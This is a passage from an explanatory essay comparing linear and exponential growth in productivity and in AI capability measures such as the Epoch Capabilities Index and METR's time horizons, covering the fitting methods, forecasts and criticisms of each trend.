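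Philippon also imagines that the American productivity boom of the 1930s had started 20 years earlier. Under exponential growth, he calculates, TFP today would be 58% higher and output per hour about twice as high, a doubling he finds "wildly implausible". Under linear growth, TFP would be about 10% higher and GDP about 15% higher. But his calculation adds 20 years of fast growth, and a defender of exponential growth could reply that an earlier boom would also have ended earlier, leaving a much smaller difference today.

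### More researchers, but no larger gains

In the table above, growth is linear at a φ of 0 only if research effort is constant, and it has not been. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research effort by the "effective number of researchers", which is spending on research and development divided by a scientist's wage. In an example from Clancy's OECD review of the debate, also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, and so does one that spends $80 million when they earn $80,000.

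By this measure, US research effort has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s. If φ were 0, the yearly gain in TFP should also have risen about 20-fold, but on Philippon's figures it has stayed the same. For the yearly gain to stay constant while L rises 20-fold, A^φ has to fall to a twentieth. Since TFP rose about 4.6-fold between 1933 and 2019, this requires a φ of about −2.

Jones and colleagues nevertheless interpret their results as showing a φ close to zero. That matches the path of TFP if the calculation leaves out research effort. They acknowledge that additive growth does not explain why more research has not produced faster growth.

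Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. They define research productivity as the percentage growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip has kept doubling about every two years (Moore's law). But they estimate that each doubling takes about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by the same factor.

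Alexey Guzey and colleagues objected in 2021 that this conclusion depends on expecting exponential growth. Measured by transistors added per researcher each year, productivity has risen enormously. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes the same point. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added vastly more transistors than the first. On this view, it isn't surprising that the latest doubling took 25 times as many researchers.

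According to Clancy, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, so percentage growth slowed from 1.5% to 1.0% a year. Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas became harder to find, while their critics would say that the same effort kept producing the same gain. Clancy finds that the two sides largely agree about the data but disagree about which measure of progress to use.

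For corn, a φ of 0 fits well, because constant effort produced constant gains. But the additive model doesn't fit the whole economy, even if progress is defined as a constant yearly gain in TFP, because each effective researcher now contributes about a twentieth as much to that gain as in the 1930s.

Guzey and Eigil Rischel also object that much progress comes from new kinds of technology, not from improvements to old ones. People invented cars instead of breeding faster horses. TFP should capture some of this, but Guzey and his co-authors argue that it is a poor measure of innovation. Clancy notes that TFP growth can also slow because consumers spend more on services or workers move less often between regions.

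Errors in measuring research effort could account for part of the 20-fold rise. Formal research spending covers only some of the work that leads to innovation, and data from before the Second World War are usually missing. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, criticise Bloom and colleagues for comparing productivity growth with the number of researchers in the same year, because research adds to a stock of knowledge that affects productivity over a long period.

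A growing research effort can also produce linear growth if only the best idea matters, a possibility Philippon takes from Charles Jones. Suppose researchers draw ideas at random from an exponential distribution of quality, in which very good ideas are rare. The best of 1,000 draws is on average about 7.5 times as good as a typical idea, and the best of 2,000 about 8.2 times. Each doubling of the number of draws adds the same amount, about 0.7, so the best idea improves linearly when the number of draws grows exponentially. If research effort stayed constant, the best idea would improve more and more slowly.

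Philippon suggests that productivity may be limited by how fast people learn to use new technology rather than by the supply of new ideas, since countries well behind the frontier also grow linearly. In that case, hiring more researchers would do little to raise the yearly gain.

### Breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930

The yearly gain has changed over the centuries. Philippon built a record of frontier TFP since 1550, using Britain until 1930 and the United States afterwards. Because direct estimates start only in 1890, he approximated earlier British TFP by raising GDP per capita to the power 2/3, which assumes that hours worked per person did not change. He found almost no growth before 1650, then three periods of roughly linear growth, each much steeper than the one before.

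| Period | Yearly gain (TFP in 1930 = 100) | Gain as a share of TFP at the start | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.1 | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.5 | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Since 1930 | 4.2 | 4.2% | 1.7% |

Philippon attributes the breaks mainly to general-purpose technologies, inventions such as electricity that improve many industries at once. Such a technology makes many existing ideas more useful, so for a while growth looks multiplicative. The effect can take decades. Electric power and the internal combustion engine date from the nineteenth century, but much of the productivity gain came between 1928 and 1950, as engineers improved aircraft engines and factories used far more horsepower and electricity.

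The break around 1830 fits the usual history of industrialisation. The break around 1650 is harder to explain because it came before the Industrial Revolution. It may partly reflect longer working hours, as rural families took up cottage industry. England also had no food crises between 1650 and 1725.

The size of the 1930 break is uncertain. The ninefold jump in the table comes partly from the switch from British to American data, and in American data alone the gain rises a little more than threefold. The historian Alexander Field called 1929–41 the most technologically progressive years in US economic history, but Marginal Revolution's *New results on total factor productivity and the import of creative destruction* (2017) quotes research by Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer that rejects the claim that TFP grew faster in the 1930s than at any other time in the century. Even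 if the 1930s set no record, the yearly gain could still have changed lastingly around then, which is all Philippon's model requires.

### Do the rising slopes add up to exponential growth?

A series of ever steeper lines can look much like an exponential curve. In the discussion of Jason Crawford's post for The Roots of Progress, the reader who raised the catch-up problem also objected that Philippon's line with breaks has an unfair advantage, because a line with even one break has four adjustable numbers and an exponential curve has two. When the reader simulated 133 years of exponential growth with random shocks, a line with one break consistently fitted the results better than an exponential curve.

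In *Report likelihood ratios*, the same reader then gave both models equal flexibility, with three breaks and 11 adjustable numbers each. The data, Philippon's approximation of British TFP, were 3,742 times as probable under the exponential model as under the linear one. The reader warns against taking that figure literally, because the software may not have found the best fit for either model. Still, the result suggests that the British record doesn't support straight lines over exponential segments.

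The objection is weaker for the period since 1930. Jones and colleagues let the exponential model's growth rate change twice and the linear model's increment change only once. The linear model still had nearly all the weight in ten-year forecasts of US TFP by 2022.

Across the three periods in the table above, growth was faster than exponential, even if it was linear within each one. The average growth rate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% and then to 1.7% a year, whereas under exponential growth it would have stayed constant.

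In a simple model by Philippon, TFP usually rises by the same amount each year, but each year there is a 0.5% to 1% chance that a new general-purpose technology changes that amount. The new amount is proportional to the level of TFP at the time, so growth is linear between breaks but roughly exponential over many of them. The model is therefore consistent with a large part of the objection.

Crawford, writing in The Roots of Progress, thinks Philippon's model is incomplete. If growth speeds up over the long run, the breaks should become larger and closer together, but the model gives them the same chance every year and does not explain their size. Crawford also asks why computers have not yet caused a visible break, and whether one is still to come. Such a break might take a long time to notice, since Philippon's calculations suggest that forecasters with the data available at the time would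 not have recognised the break of 1830 until about 1850.

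## Do combined AI benchmark scores rise in a straight line?

Since September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI benchmarks, has risen in close to a straight line, by about 14 points a year. It rose more slowly on average before then, so the best scores since 2023 look more like two straight lines than one, much as US productivity does before and after 1930. The best models of November 2026 scored well above the newer line. The period since September 2024 is also so short that a gentle exponential curve fits the scores about as well as a straight line.

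### Why one benchmark cannot settle the matter

Economists can track GDP per capita for decades, but a benchmark is useful for only a few years. Scores can't go above 100% or below 0%, so a benchmark can't distinguish between models at either limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models get almost everything right.

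Benchmark scores can also speed up or slow down between 0% and 100% while the underlying ability improves at a steady pace. A model's score barely moves while the questions are far too hard, climbs quickly once some come within reach, and flattens when few are left to get right. Seen alone, the lower half of this S-curve looks like an acceleration and the upper half looks like a slowdown.

### How the ECI joins many benchmarks

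The ECI gives each model a single number, estimated from its scores on several benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it, which uses one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

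Take two invented benchmarks with a slope of 0.2, an easy one with a difficulty of 125 and a hard one with a difficulty of 155. The formula gives these scores for two models:

| | Easy benchmark (D = 125) | Hard benchmark (D = 155) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (C = 130) | 73% | 1% |
| Newer model (C = 150) | 99% | 27% |

A future model with a capability of 170, another 20 points higher, would score almost 100% on the easy benchmark and 95% on the hard one. This second step in capability is as large as the first, but progress would seem to have stopped on the easy benchmark and sped up on the hard one. At 14 points a year, the best score on either benchmark would rise from 5% to 95% in about two years, roughly as quickly as real benchmarks saturate.

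In practice, researchers know the scores and have to infer the capabilities from them. Suppose the older model took only the easy benchmark and the newer model took only the hard one. They have no test in common, so comparing them requires a third model that took both. If the third model scored 95% on the easy benchmark and 5% on the hard one, the formula places it about 15 points above the easy benchmark and 15 points below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 30 points harder. The older model's 73% places it 5 points above the easy benchmark, and the newer model's 27% places it 5 points below the hard one, so the newer model is 20 points ahead.

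Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and they left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

Only the difference between C and D affects the predictions, so they stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) to 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) to 150. The index has no maximum, and its zero is arbitrary, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean that it is 15% more capable. Whether every point represents an equal amount of capability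 is a separate question.

The approach is related to item response theory, a statistical method for estimating people's ability and the difficulty of questions from right and wrong answers. Item response theory works with individual questions, but the ECI uses a model's average score on each benchmark, because developers often publish nothing more detailed. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight.

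The ECI formula uses neither release dates nor computing power, so a straight line in the index does not come from the formula. But a single number cannot capture every difference between models. The index's predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index, as does any tuning by developers to raise their models' scores.

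### The trend since 2023

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Using ECI data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to reasoning models and another to all other models. Each line uses only models that had the best score of their kind when they came out.

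The reasoning line covers 13 models and rises by 14 points a year. The other line covers ten models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises by 6 points a year. The next table compares some of the reasoning models with their line.

| Model | Release | ECI | Value on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
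| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

GPT-5 Pro is the furthest of the 13 models from the line, about 2 points below it. The fit is close for a series that rose by 26 points, though part of the smoothness comes from counting only record holders.

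The line for non-reasoning models fits much less well. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in February 2024 by only 0.3 points. Over the next twelve months, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 11 points. The rate of 6 points a year therefore averages a nearly flat year and a fast one. In the fast year, non-reasoning models improved almost as quickly as reasoning models have since, which makes it less likely that reasoning alone explains the faster pace.

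### Why an earlier analysis found 8 and 15 points a year

Epoch AI had previously estimated that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. For that analysis, it fitted a continuous line with one bend to every record score from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and April 8, 2024 gave the closest fit. The later analysis sorts models by type instead of by date, and starts with GPT-4.

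Starting in 2021 makes the early slope steeper. DeepMind's Gopher scored 104 in December 2021 and GPT-4 scored 126 fifteen months later. That is a rise of about 17 points a year, faster than the recent trend, though the early scores are very uncertain (Gopher's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110). The slow period in the later analysis begins just after this climb, with a model far ahead of others at the time.

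The date of the bend also depends on the method. With two separate lines, the reasoning line was already nearly 5 points above the other in September 2024. A continuous line can't jump like that, so it has to start climbing earlier to reach the reasoning models' scores. This may be why it bends five months before the first reasoning model came out.

The two sets of estimates are compatible. Epoch AI resampled its data to estimate ranges for the earlier analysis's slopes: 6 to 11 points a year for the first and 13 to 18 for the second. The later analysis's slopes, 6.4 and 14.2 before rounding, fall inside those ranges.

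The evidence for a bend is mixed. The bent line beat a single straight line on the Akaike information criterion, the measure Lange and colleagues used for GDP, in 90% of the resampled datasets. But Ho and colleagues, who found a break in the same month with a similar method, also tested their method on simulated records in which progress never sped up, and it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of them. In the real data the pace rose 1.95-fold, just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for detection.

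Neither analysis compared the bent line with a smooth curve. If progress had been speeding up gradually since 2021, a bent line would also have fit better than a straight one.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) made the missing comparison by testing eight curves on four measures of capability. In the equations for these curves, y is the capability score, t is time in years, and the other letters are numbers chosen to fit the data.

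| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with an optional bend | A single line, or two joined lines if the data justify it | Constant before and after the bend |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
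| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by a constant amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

The first measure was the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022. The second was the logarithm of the time horizon. The research organisation METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

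Epoch AI built the other two measures itself. One combines results from several mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school competitions to the much harder FrontierMath. The other uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. For both, Epoch AI had results on individual questions or tasks, so it could use full item response theory. The formula is the same as the ECI's, except that each question has its own difficulty and slope. For WeirdML, the analysts first corrected the scores for lucky guesses and for tasks on which a perfect score is impossible.

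They judged each curve by how well it forecast later results, as Philippon had done for productivity, using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to the results up to June 2024 and measured its prediction errors on the later results. Then they added the next result, refitted the curves and measured the errors again, repeating this to the end of the record. The first cutoff was earlier for time horizons and later for the other two measures, so that every curve started with at least four or five points.

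The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch AI chose this period in advance because it was long enough to test a forecast without using up too much of the short data history. It also repeated the test with different selections of data. One version used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another drew a line between successive record scores and used its value on each day, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

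Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line forecast best, with no sign of a speed-up.

But several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines. The analysts removed one result at a time, or one block of days at a time, and checked whether another curve would then have won. For every measure that showed a speed-up, more than one accelerating curve passed this check, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not pin down a precise growth rate. The test is therefore good evidence against one straight line since 2023 on three of the four measures, but much weaker evidence that progress has been linear since reasoning models arrived, because a gradually accelerating curve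 could fit most of the same data.

The two-line model also benefits from hindsight. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 would not have known that a new kind of AI model would soon appear and need its own line. Philippon's lines with breaks met a similar objection. Testing on unseen data reduces the problem, but the analysts still decided where to divide the AI models after seeing what happened.

The division is blurry. Around the same time, developers began giving models more computing power to answer questions and relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Any of these changes could have sped up progress.

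Reinforcement learning might explain why WeirdML is different. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and the three measures that sped up lean towards those subjects. WeirdML also involves programming, but it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. Progress on tasks with no easily checked answer may not have sped up as much either. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a speed-up.

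### Could the recent line be an exponential curve?

An exponential curve would have looked much the same so far. Suppose the ECI started at o1-mini's 136.6 in September 2024 and initially rose by 14 points a year, or about 10%. By June 2026, linear growth would have taken it to 161 and exponential growth to just over 163. That gap of about 2 points is smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval, for example, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or about 3 points either side of its score.

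The gap is even smaller when both curves are fitted freely to the data. The best-fitting straight line and exponential curve for the 13 reasoning models stay within about 0.4 points of each other from September 2024 to June 2026. If both continued, they would not be 3 points apart until about September 2027.

The rule of thumb from Jones and colleagues also suggests that the data cover too short a period to tell linear from exponential growth. With an initial growth rate of 10% and a measurement error of about 2 points, telling them apart takes a little over two years, even if the initial rate is known exactly, and the 13 models span only 21 months.

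These figures measure growth from the ECI's zero, which Epoch AI could have put anywhere. If growth were measured from a score of 100 instead, the same initial pace would be 38% a year, and exponential growth would have reached about 171 by June 2026. Epoch AI's own exponential formula avoids this problem by including a constant, a, which is fitted to the data and sets the level from which growth is measured. The constant also makes the curve more flexible, and so harder to distinguish from a line.

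### The results since June 2026

The newest scores are above the fitted line. Adding 14 points a year to o1-mini's score gives about 167 for November 2026, and the fitted line, which starts slightly higher, gives 168. On November 11, Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The fitted line does not reach 174 until about April 2027.

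A score this high is unusual but possible if the line is right. Epoch AI had calculated a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174 for a record-setting model released that week, and Claude Fable 5.2 is at the very top of that range. The score isn't evidence for the gentle exponential curve either, because that curve reaches only about 169 when extended to November. If the recent pace continues, it would suggest that the line has steepened again, or that scores follow a curve that bends upwards much more sharply.

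The timing of releases exaggerates the change. No model released between early June and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, so on September 1 the record was still 162.5, almost 3 points below the trend line. Ten weeks later, the record was 6 points above it. An analyst could have reported a slowdown in late summer, yet measuring only from June to November gives a pace of about 27 points a year, twice the trend.

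Part of the rise may come from changes to the index. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results can shift the scores of older models. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead, ProPakistani, a news site, reported its score as 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro's as 160. By September their scores were 162.5 and 161.7. GPT-5 is fixed at 150, so their distance above it had grown by about 15%, although neither model had changed. If another revision of the same size happened before November, it would account for about 3 of the 6 points between Claude Fable 5.2 and the line.

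A second developer has reached about the same level, which makes a fluke less likely. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the other model at the top of the ECI. Hong tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

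## Does the length of task that AI can complete grow exponentially?

METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that an AI model can complete, has grown exponentially since 2019. It doubled about every seven months in the first estimates and now doubles about every four. Linear growth fits the data badly, and newer models have already passed the plateau implied by an S-curve published in February 2026. It is less clear whether growth sped up once, around 2024, or is still speeding up.

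### How METR turns test results into hours

A time horizon is easier to interpret than an ECI score because it is measured in units of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from about a second to about 16 hours.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. Each AI model then attempts every task about six times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

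For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t).

A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means success falls more sharply as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. At that length the left side is zero, so log₂(t) equals α/β. For example, a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 would have a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon would be 12 minutes.

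The last step is to plot the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The earlier steps do not use release dates, so Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call the exponential growth "entirely empirical" in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

A two-hour horizon means that a model has an average success rate of about 50% on tasks that take people two hours. AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so the horizon isn't the time a model can work unattended. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a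 third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The estimates of how long tasks take humans are the weakest part of the data. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for this uncertainty and for people's failed attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

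The doubling time is so stable because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, which moves the line on the logarithmic chart up without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, the measured times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

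### From seven months to four

Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the enlarged test, the length of task that AI can complete had doubled every 4.3 months since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, came out in November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length now doubles about every 3.6 months,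 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

These differences in doubling time produce large differences in annual growth. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year. One that doubles every 4.3 months grows 7-fold, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows 10-fold.

### Too few long tasks

The horizons of the newest models are much less certain than those of older ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to about 16 months of growth at a doubling time of 4.3 months.

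The interval is so wide because a capable model succeeds at nearly every task in the test. METR then has to estimate where the success rate would fall to 50% from a handful of very long tasks, and for many of these, the figure for how long a human would take is a guess. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

The problem worsened in June, when METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, partly because of information from Anthropic, the model's developer. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based that judgement mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic.

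The November update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, so horizons of a week can now be measured. But the lengths of these tasks are partly estimates, and changing the tasks can itself change the results. The fall in the doubling time from 4.3 to 3.6 months could therefore be partly due to the new test.

### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the results of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponential, is nearly straight in the middle and levels off at a ceiling. Growth in hours speeds up until the inflection point, halfway to the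 ceiling, and then slows.

Kwa and colleagues had also fitted a sigmoid, and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to newer data and found an inflection point on June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper came out. They interpret the horizon as having grown roughly linearly since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

The mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the curve and the data, was 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, as the size of the errors implies, the sigmoid typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

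That comparison depends almost entirely on the newest models. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was 137, so a 10% error is 0.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 13.7 minutes for GPT-5. Because the errors are squared, the GPT-5 error counts more than a thousand times as much. On METR's logarithmic scale, equal percentage errors count equally, so the models from 2019 to 2023 matter as much as the recent ones.

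Ge and colleagues also fitted their sigmoid to minimise squared error in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to minimise squared error in the logarithm of minutes, so scoring both in minutes favours the sigmoid. The sigmoid has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and neither curve was tested on models left out of the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all this and call the comparison unfair. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to prove that a plateau is coming.

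Another of their results shows that the error scores are weak evidence about the shape of growth. One of their more complex models combines two exponentials and includes METR's curve as a limiting case, so it should be able to fit at least as well. But its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve. Much of that gap must come from their fitting method, which matched successes and failures on individual tasks instead of the horizons themselves.

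METR gives a different reason for not using sigmoids. The early part of a sigmoid is almost identical to an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. When a sigmoid has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential it initially followed is only 11% higher. Even at the inflection point, the exponential is twice as high, a difference too small to detect with a confidence interval as wide as Claude Opus 4.6's.

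### How separate S-curves can look exponential

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation of why growth might level off. They divide an AI system's ability into a base model and reasoning, and multiply the two:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning).

Base and reasoning each follow their own sigmoid over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The reasoning term is zero for models that do not reason. The fitted base sigmoid reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning sigmoid was projected to reach its own in June 2026.

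A series of S-curves can look exponential if each one multiplies the horizon. If a new technology arrives every two years, and each one raises the horizon tenfold before it stops improving, the horizon goes from 1 minute to 10, then 100, then 1,000. It doubles every 7.2 months on average, close to METR's original estimate. New general-purpose technologies have a similar effect in Philippon's theory of productivity, but in this example growth stops if no new technology arrives.

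Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a less favourable case, in which several technologies improve exponentially from the start and level off one after another. With three technologies, the growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 and finally to 0, so the line on a logarithmic chart bends downwards long before the plateau. METR's line has bent upwards since 2024. The theorem cannot produce that upward bend, which requires a new technology to add growth when it arrives, as reasoning does in Ge and colleagues' fitted model.

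Their fitted model is reasonable as a description of 2024 and 2025, when reasoning models brought rapid gains. Its weak point is the date of the plateau, which came from assuming a sigmoid. In February 2026, the reasoning sigmoid's inflection point was still four months away, so the data did not yet show a slowdown in reasoning.

### How the forecasts have done

The models released since then count heavily against both S-curves. The single sigmoid's ceiling is twice its level in June 2025. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August, had one of 137 minutes, so the ceiling should be around four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. METR had published that result in December, but Ge and colleagues' data ended a few days before the model's release. Even the lower end of the interval for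 Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

The two-technology model allowed more growth, and its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026. By then, a horizon doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level would have reached nearly seven hours. After its inflection point in June, the reasoning term could at most double the total, and the base term had little left to add. On this rough calculation, the forecast would level off at no more than about 15 hours, whereas GPT-6 Astra's horizon is a 40-hour working week.

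The table compares that figure with simple forecasts that start at Claude Opus 4.5's five hours. The linear forecast continues the average monthly gain between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, which is generous to linear growth because gains were much smaller before o3.

| Forecast | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Linear growth, 26 minutes a month | 10 hours |
| Two-technology model | At most about 15 hours |
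| Doubling every 7 months | 16 hours |
| Doubling every 4.3 months | 35 hours |
| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours |

The reported figure is four times the linear forecast. The forecast that assumes exponential growth at METR's January pace comes closest, though it is also slightly low. The reported figure could be far off, but it would have to be four times too high for the linear forecast to be right.

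Expert forecasts have also been too low. In January 2026, Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

### Is growth faster than exponential?

The doubling time has fallen since 2019, so in that sense growth has been faster than exponential. One explanation is that growth switched once, around 2024, from one exponential trend to a faster one. Another is that growth is accelerating continuously, as in hyperbolic growth. If the next doubling took 110 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about the next three years.

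METR compared how well linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves fit the length of task that models released up to March 2025 could complete, and the exponential fit much better than the others. Most of the speed-up in growth came after that date. Epoch AI's more recent curve test did not clearly distinguish a single change in the growth rate from gradual acceleration.

The bend may be partly an artefact. Joel Becker of METR, in *Straight lines on graphs*, doubts that reinforcement learning explains the bend. He suspects that METR's tasks have come to resemble the ones developers train on, because both need answers that a computer can check easily. Some of the harder tasks also let the AI run the scoring program as often as it likes, which suits an AI better than a person. With only about 20 effective data points, a run of models that do well by chance can look like a change in trend.

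Nguyen and Fithian found another possible cause of the faster growth when they re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best systems passed through the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o3 in 2025, which would have made growth look faster in those years. This cannot explain why the horizon, now many hours long, has kept doubling at least as quickly since then.

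For now, the best description is that task length grows exponentially and has grown faster since about 2024, doubling roughly every four months. The drop in doubling time from 4.3 to 3.6 months is too small, and the change of tasks too recent, to show that growth is still speeding up.

### Work that a computer cannot score

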